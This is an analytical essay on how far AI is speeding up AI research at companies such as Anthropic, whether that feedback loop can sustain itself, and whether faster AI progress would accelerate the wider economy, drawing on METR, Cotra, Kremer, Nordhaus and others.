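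Anthropic's estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research rose quickly during 2026. In April it said that AI's contribution was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its private estimate was just below a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires a doubled pace plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

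It is hard to tell whether these statements overstate or understate progress. A company about to sell shares benefits from looking fast, but one with a safety threshold at 2 also has a reason to report a number just below it.

In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that its researchers want the help enough to give up other uses of chips for it, but the figure doesn't measure how much faster they now make discoveries.

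### Code counts and staff surveys

Companies often report what share of their code AI writes. This share is a poor measure of research speed, because it could reach 100 percent whether AI had made programming twice as fast or fifty times as fast. The volume of code is more informative. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

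Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, worked out what this implies. If researchers used to spend a fraction β of their time on coding, and code output has risen by a factor M, the simplest economic model gives

U = M^β

where U is the rise in a researcher's total output. With half of the time on coding and eight times the code, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This answer barely depends on how well extra code can replace other research work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers move their time away from coding, so they can produce eight times the code only if AI makes coding extremely fast. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times faster, and researchers would spend 17 percent of their time on it. At an elasticity of 2, coding would have to be only 4.8 times faster, and researchers would spend 83 percent of their time on it. Total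 output rises 2.75-fold at the lower elasticity and 2.91-fold at the higher one.

The larger uncertainty is whether a line of code is still as valuable as before. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a comparable task when they could use AI. Correcting for that cuts Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Researchers also write code they would not have bothered with before, such as a web page for viewing their experiments, and some do so because it has become fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for the effect of coding tools alone.

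That figure covers only labour, and research also needs compute. If labour has a weight of 0.55, an estimate Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, then 2.8 times the labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and twice the labour makes it about 1.5 times as fast. So an eightfold rise in code amounts to a fairly ordinary improvement in research speed, at least by the middle of the year. AI may also have helped with other tasks, which would raise the total.

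Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. Anthropic's researchers reported in the spring that AI had raised their output about fourfold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that its staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of problems with the sample size, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic had not published the question or how long people spent answering it.

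People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had actually made them about 20 percent slower. Few people would expect the same result today, because AI is far better and those developers had little practice with it. But their misjudgment is still a reason to be careful with the latest figure, an average of 12-fold from informal polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji. METR called this figure very loose evidence.

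### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace of AI progress means AI must be speeding up researchers' work far more than twofold, perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment.

Cotra's argument has three steps. First, capabilities depend on both software and training compute, and compute is growing no faster than before, so software has to supply all of the acceleration. If each used to contribute half of the progress, doubling the overall pace requires software to progress three times as fast. Second, software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If these have equal weights and experiments have not sped up, tripling software progress takes nine times the labour. Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed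 to maintain the pace keeps rising. Allowing for some uncertainty about the starting figure, she estimates that 4 to 9 times the labour is needed before the third step, and about 10 times after it.

She means that each researcher works ten times as fast, as if ten days passed inside the company for every day outside. That would achieve more than having ten times as many employees.

The arithmetic is sound, but it magnifies any error in its starting number. The table repeats the first two steps for other starting numbers, again assuming that software previously accounted for half of progress.

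| Overall pace | Software pace | Labour needed, weight one half | Labour needed, weight one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 5.8 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times | 14 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 125 times |

METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers thus implies a threefold speed-up, close to what Kwa got from code. The 1.7 that METR attributes to AI implies a speed-up of about sixfold. Cotra's figure holds only if nearly the full doubling is real and due to AI. A lower weight on labour would make the required speed-up hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt either the low weight or the doubling.

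The assumption about experiments is just as important. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but on the public evidence, Anthropic may still have given its researchers more compute for experiments. If it did, they needed less help from AI. The squaring also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour could triple the pace of software progress.

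Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that if AI caused most of a doubling, the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks must be wrong. But the result doesn't test the moderate view that a shortage of compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

The last step, from 9 to 10, is in the right direction, but Cotra admits that the true figure could be much higher or lower. She finds it striking that staff report a similar number, but the agreement adds little evidence because of how Anthropic collected those reports.

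Cotra also says that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her reasoning gives no grounds for expecting it to compound, because she estimates how much AI helps today, and compounding depends on how much more the next model will help.

### Fifteen percent a point

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that quantity in September. They ask how much one additional ECI point has to raise research effort before the loop can sustain itself. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

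return to research × rise in research effort per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1

The last number, 6.5, comes from Epoch AI's data on compute and capabilities, and means that gaining a point takes about 15 percent more effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research, the ratio called r in earlier estimates, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Gaining a point through better software alone therefore takes about 15 percent more research effort, which the previous point supplies if it made research 15 percent more productive.

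Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Under this model, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

The actual gain per point seems to have been below the threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had shown that AI made engineers faster. If the survey's fourfold gain is accurate, it works out to about 9 percent a point over those 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably too high, and it applies to people's tasks rather than to research as a whole. If labour counts for half, the gain drops to about 4 percent a point.

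A loop at 9 percent has 0.6 of the threshold strength, and one at 4 percent has about 0.3. By the formula at the start of this section, the first would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop, and the second 1.4 times as fast. METR's later measurements fall in the same range, so a loop well below the threshold would produce roughly the acceleration that Anthropic's figures show.

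Even Cotra's tenfold figure, spread over the same 16 points, gives only about 15 percent a point, which is right at the threshold. But Cotra counts labour as half of research, so ten times the labour is only about three times the research effort, or 7 percent a point. Anthropic's internal models had also gained more points by October, which lowers the average per point further.

But an average can hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they say their result doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's findings that the benefit of each point must have grown recently. If most of the gain came with the last few points, the newest point could be worth more than 15 percent even though the average point is not.

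The threshold is also less firm than it sounds, because it depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Here is the threshold at four published rates of improvement, still assuming research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 14% |
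| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated the tenfold rate in 2026, and his estimate covers every stage of building a model. If it is right, the threshold is 7 percent, and even the 9 percent estimate exceeds it. But companies have greatly increased the compute they give AI researchers. If effort has more than tripled each year as a result, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

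Davidson has reassessed each link in the loop. He now thinks better models add much more research labour than he used to believe. He has raised his estimate of what extra labour achieves only slightly, because compute could still become a bottleneck, and his estimate of what extra research effort achieves by a bit more. He concludes that it "could still go either way", which fits the numbers better than a confident yes or no.

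### Naam's case against an explosion

The best-known sceptical case, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* by the technology forecaster and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), appeared six weeks before METR published. Naam argues that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Smith (2026), who had published the essay on his blog, describes it in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* as an argument that an explosion is not imminent.

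That shortfall is much larger than the one Cunningham and colleagues found. If Naam's factor refers to the same kind of loop strength, each improvement leads to only 0.1 to 0.2 of another, and AI would eventually make progress 11 to 25 percent faster. On that reading, METR's findings are a serious problem for Naam's estimate, because an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 implies a strength of about 0.4, which would make the loop only about two and a half times too weak. The two ranges agree only near the bottom of METR's. If the overall acceleration is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80 percent of it, the strength is about 0.2.

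This calculation assumes that the pace of progress has settled, but it may still change. If the feedback loop has only begun to take effect, the pace will keep rising and the calculation underestimates the loop's strength. It overestimates that strength if researchers are making a batch of improvements that AI has suddenly made easy, because the pace will then fall back.

Cunningham and colleagues show how such a temporary spurt could happen. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, and further progress would depend on people improving the other process. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50 percent efficient, it can become at most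 twice as efficient. AI probably helps most with work that a computer can check quickly, such as this code, and least with designing new kinds of model.

The feedback loop might also rely on narrow skills. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and Naam found earlier that AI's performance on companies' real work lagged far behind its benchmark results. AI could get steadily better at tuning algorithms and passing benchmarks without getting much better at choosing research directions. That would still count as acceleration by the usual measures, but it would probably stall once tuning stopped producing gains. Narrow progress could also lead to broader advances, for instance if an AI optimising for a benchmark discovered a way to learn from much less data.

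Naam's critics can cite METR's statement that it saw no significant bottleneck over the next twelve months. But METR was not confident of this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks.

They can also point out that the doubters have recently been wrong more often. In 2025, METR asked forecasters for the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts put it at 20 percent and specialist forecasters at 8 percent, but METR now says that a threefold pace at Anthropic would not surprise it. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Insiders were more bullish. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a demonstration with a less advanced model. He gave a 60 percent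 chance that a system able to build its successor on its own would exist by the end of 2028.

The sceptics were wrong about how soon AI would help. They may still be right that the help will not compound, and Naam's estimate looks too low but remains useful, because the best available calibration still puts the feedback loop below the threshold.

### What would settle it

Most of the missing numbers already exist inside AI companies or would be fairly easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues have published a list of data requests, and Kwa adds one about how researchers use their time. The most useful requests are listed below.

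| Measurement | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models built since 2024, with efficiency gains at several model sizes | The return to research, and whether gains depend on ever-larger models |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers, year by year | How fast research effort is growing; nobody outside has data on spending on AI researchers |
| A trial that gives some teams the newest model and others the previous one, chosen at random | How much research effort a point on the index adds |
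| Randomly assigned budgets of labour and compute | How well labour can make up for missing experiments |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How much of the acceleration AI caused |
| Hours that researchers spend coding, before and after AI | Whether the rise in code reflects a rise in research |

Ho and Whitfill also proposed the budget experiment, which would be expensive at a leading company, though using AI agents in place of human researchers could cost less. It would be even cheaper for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. Their answers would share some of the weaknesses of other surveys, but managers already choose between staff and compute whenever they set a budget.

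Repeating METR's assessment in late 2027, with the same method and with unreleased models included, could also begin to distinguish three possibilities, provided that the benchmarks still have room for the models to improve. If the loop has about half the threshold strength, the pace of progress should level off near twice the old rate. If the loop is above the threshold, the pace should keep rising even when a company hires and buys chips no faster than before. If 2026 was a spurt, the pace should fall.

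## Testing the scope: would faster AI progress speed up everything else?

An AI company could double the pace of its own research without changing how fast anyone builds houses or tests drugs. Good predicted acceleration in AI, while Kurzweil, in his law of accelerating returns, predicted it across technology as a whole. Extending Good's argument to Kurzweil's conclusion requires showing that AI will speed up the slow parts of science and the economy, or that people can do without them.

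Anthropic's forecasts vary widely depending on this step. In October 2026 Jack Clark said at an International Monetary Fund lecture in Bangkok that the singularity had arrived. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), he also presented scenarios in which AI makes the American economy of 2030 larger by 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent. In the most extreme scenario, AI takes over complex scientific work and improves itself, and growth reaches 15.4 percent a year.

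### A million years of growth

History offers one long case of new ideas speeding up a whole economy. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that for most of the past million years, more people meant more inventors, and better technology allowed the land to feed more people. Anyone can copy an invention, so if each person is equally likely to have a good idea, twice the population improves technology twice as fast. When food limits numbers, population grows only as fast as technology allows. Its growth rate is then proportional to its size:

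(1/P) dP/dt = kP

where P is population and k is a constant. This is the hyperbola that world population roughly followed until about 1970, though Kremer's figures for prehistory are largely guesswork.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500 the larger regions broadly had denser populations and more advanced technology, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

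Kremer's loop broke in the 1960s. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year and has since fallen below 1 percent, mainly because richer parents had fewer children. Technology kept improving but no longer produced ever more inventors. AI could restore that link, because a richer economy can buy more chips and run more AI researchers. But the original loop had run for millennia before it stopped, and nothing in the earlier population figures indicated that it would.

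Hanson's three growth periods suggest that growth speeds up in sudden jumps instead of along a smooth curve. By his figures, output grew almost 250 times as fast among farmers as among hunters, and about 144 times as fast in the industrial era as among farmers. Another jump of that size would cut the world economy's doubling time from 6.3 years to between 9 and 16 days, though two jumps may be too few to extrapolate from.

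Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, doubts that even the industrial jump is a useful precedent. British output per person grew 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652 and 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913, a roughly 15-fold acceleration. But growth varied so much from year to year that people in 1700 had often lived through years at ten times the long-run average, which are much rarer today. Measured against normal yearly variation, a comparable acceleration now would raise growth in the richest economies to only about 2.8 percent. This is a good reply to the argument that explosive growth seems no more incredible today than industrial growth would have seemed in 1700. It is a weaker guide to what AI could do, since the variability of a farming economy has little to do with how productive machines can become.

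### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs of a singularity in current data, defining it as the point at which economic growth passes 20 percent a year. He argues that better computers can bring this about only if information can readily replace labour and materials in production, because consumers "cannot eat the electronic output" of their iPhones. This means the elasticity of substitution between information capital (computers, software and the like) and other inputs must be above 1. In his simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years.

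He then checked six signs of such a process in American data.

| Sign | Result | Singularity expected |
|---|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | In about 100 years |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | – |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | In more than 100 years |
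| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | – |

The tests are better at detecting an acceleration than at dating one. Nordhaus got his first date by extending a straight line. If capital's share of income keeps rising by about half a percentage point a year, then around 2100 it reaches 80 percent, roughly the level at which growth passes 20 percent in his simulation. But an accelerating process doesn't follow a straight line, so these dates could be far too late.

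Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's signs and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. Of its 12 indicators in 2026, two give strong evidence of a takeoff, three give mild evidence and seven are neutral. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both had been rising for years, and the lab's method counts a continuing rise as evidence, so neither necessarily reflects anything new. Growth in output and productivity, which would be the most direct evidence, is neutral.

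In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) points out that between 2002 and 2024 it grew that fast only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. Kurzweil replies that official statistics leave out most of the value of free digital products, and estimates that Facebook alone gave Americans $287 billion of value in 2020. Nordhaus's last test addresses part of this objection. If information technology were improving much faster than the statistics show, the industries that use it should have had unusually fast productivity growth, but through 2014 they had not. Consumers may still get a lot of uncounted value from digital products, but better entertainment on a phone doesn't show that medicine or transport is progressing faster.

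More recently, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, told Fortune (2026) that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average rate over the past decade. He added that confirming a trend would take several more good periods. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* likens the 2025 rise to the one after the 2009 financial crisis, when companies cut labour faster than output fell, rather than to the 1990s, when output accelerated. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 company executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had changed neither productivity nor employment at their firms over the past three years.

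### Why the slow tasks set the pace

Thorstad's bottleneck applies to any project with slow parts, not only to AI research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 percent of the work 1,000 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to about two hours, but the other ten days remain, so the whole project is only 9.9 times faster. Making the fast tasks a million times faster would save only about two more hours. The table shows how the overall speedup depends on the share of the work that AI speeds up.

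| Share made 1,000 times faster | Time for the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 days | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 days | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 1.1 days | 91 times |
| 99.9% | 4.8 hours | 500 times |
| 100% | 2.4 hours | 1,000 times |

The effect of AI depends much more on the tasks it can't do than on how good it is at the tasks it does best, although people often judge it by the tasks it does best.

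In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this reasoning to the whole economy and call it a "weak link" model. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the essential tasks that improve slowly limit output. As the products of the fast tasks get cheaper, people also spend a growing share of their money on the slow ones, as they have since farming became efficient. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power stations are only modestly more efficient, because physics limits how much work anyone can get from heat. Economic growth did not speed up over that period. Jones similarly observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive.

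The same model can also produce an explosion. Under some assumptions, income becomes infinite in finite time if machines can do every task needed to find new ideas. A superintelligence that is good only at thinking could have the same effect if it quickly found ways to improve physical work. The weak-link argument therefore implies slow growth only while some essential tasks stay slow.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to work out how long that might be by estimating which tasks American industries had automated since 1950 and projecting the process forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy improve like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. The history behind both projections is shaky, because the economists asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated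 and when, a step they call "heroic".

Critics mostly accept the model but expect the last tasks to be automated sooner. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), for example, expects earlier automation and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The economists' own results support this, since the two projections use the same equations and differ mainly in how fast machines take over.

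### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help it find better algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends only on narrow capabilities, because the feedback loop doesn't need broad ones. AI could therefore speed up its own improvement with little effect on economic output.

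How much the economy gains depends on whether each improvement in algorithms raises broad capabilities as much as the last. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles narrow capabilities but raises broad ones by 50 percent, then 25 percent, then 12.5 percent, and so on. After ten doublings, narrow capabilities have grown 1,024-fold and broad ones about 2.4-fold. Further doublings would add almost nothing to broad capabilities.

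Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Results in mathematics support this. In 2026 AI refuted Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about pairs of points in a plane, and the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In October 新智元 reported that AI had also supplied key insights into the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. These are major results, but they don't show that chemistry or construction is speeding up too.

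Even discoveries that computers can check are not all accelerating. In August METR's *Q* (2026) compared rates of public discovery in three areas:

- Software vulnerabilities showed a sharp acceleration. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 in just over seven months, compared with 6 in all of 2025.
- Mathematics had probably accelerated, although METR found this hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers per month roughly doubled between January and July, but a count of papers says nothing about their value.
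- Algorithms showed no clear acceleration on any of seven problems, including chess programs, data compression and the training of small AI models.

The result for algorithms is a puzzle for the theory, because a computer can easily check whether a program runs faster. METR suggests that people may have spent much more on AI to search for vulnerabilities, or that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. In the second case, the public record would not show an acceleration in AI research itself.

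Discoveries can also grow faster than their effects. METR cites figures showing that disclosed vulnerabilities rose 45 percent in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose 10 percent. Exploits often come months after disclosure, so the gap may narrow.

Similarly, AI could speed up writing code more than it speeds up finishing software. Suppose coding is 40 percent of the work behind a release, and AI makes it three times faster. If the other 60 percent, which is deciding what to build, testing and reviewing, takes as long as before, releases become less than 1.4 times faster.

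Laboratory science could run into the same limit. If AI helps researchers think of hypotheses faster than they can test them, untested hypotheses will pile up, and the pace of discovery will be limited by how fast researchers can test and check them.

### Slow adoption or self-building factories

In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, however quickly its abilities improve. Developers have to turn a new method into a reliable product, and then people, companies and laws have to adapt to it. Factories took almost forty years to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. In risky fields such as medicine, safety rules slow adoption further. Some knowledge also comes only from real-world practice,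 as developers of self-driving cars discovered.

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but expect slow adoption. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. After 15 years, people would be twice as rich with growth of 4.7 percent a year and ten times as rich with 16.6 percent, which would make them a hundred times as rich after 30. Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

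The main argument on the other side is that AI could do the slow work too. A company that AI runs from the start has no old habits to change, and robots that build robots would remove the shortage of workers. Forethought's chip-production loop depends on the same idea. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, an economy in which machines do every task grows at the rate

g + sA

where s is the share of output that it invests, A is the yearly output from each dollar of machines, and g is the rate at which A improves. If the economy invests a quarter of its output, each dollar of machines produces 33 cents a year, and g is 2 percent, growth is about 10 percent a year, ignoring wear and tear. Once A has doubled, growth is about 19 percent. So full automation would produce growth that keeps accelerating, but it would not begin at the doubling every year that some people in the AI industry predict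 unless the machines were far more productive than this.

Nobody has yet built such an economy. To see whether one is coming, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab calculates how much of each dollar spent on a product ultimately pays for machines and other capital, rather than workers, across the whole supply chain. In a factory system that could copy itself without human help, the share would be 100 percent. For electronics, it is flat or falling slightly. Robots may yet change that, but the first generation would still need sites, permits and human builders. The evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor for the next several years, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens once capable robots are common.

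### One project or the whole economy

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about who would benefit from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky expected the explosion to be local. A single project might find the few insights it needed, and its AI could then rewrite itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else in weeks or even hours. The AI would need little from the rest of the economy, so it would not have to wait for the economy to keep up.

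Hanson expected growth to spread. He thought that progress comes from many small improvements, too many for one team to make alone, and that others copy or buy most of them. Britain led the Industrial Revolution but never outgrew the rest of the world combined, because its neighbours adopted its methods. To take over, a single project would have to improve faster by itself than all its competitors could while trading with one another.

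AI development has so far looked more like Hanson's picture. Several companies have models of similar ability, they depend on a worldwide supply chain for chips, and they sell their products to the public. But Yudkowsky was more accurate about how AI would work, since one general training method produced systems that can write, program and prove theorems. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, and METR measured a larger acceleration at Anthropic than across all developers.

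A small lead could matter far more if progress sped up. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rivals. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, its algorithms are about 1.2 times as efficient as theirs. If efficiency doubles every month, the same lead makes them eight times as efficient. Rivals who could copy each advance within a month would reduce that advantage to a factor of two. Whether growth would be concentrated or shared therefore depends largely on how long a company can keep its methods secret and whether its rivals have enough chips to use what they copy.
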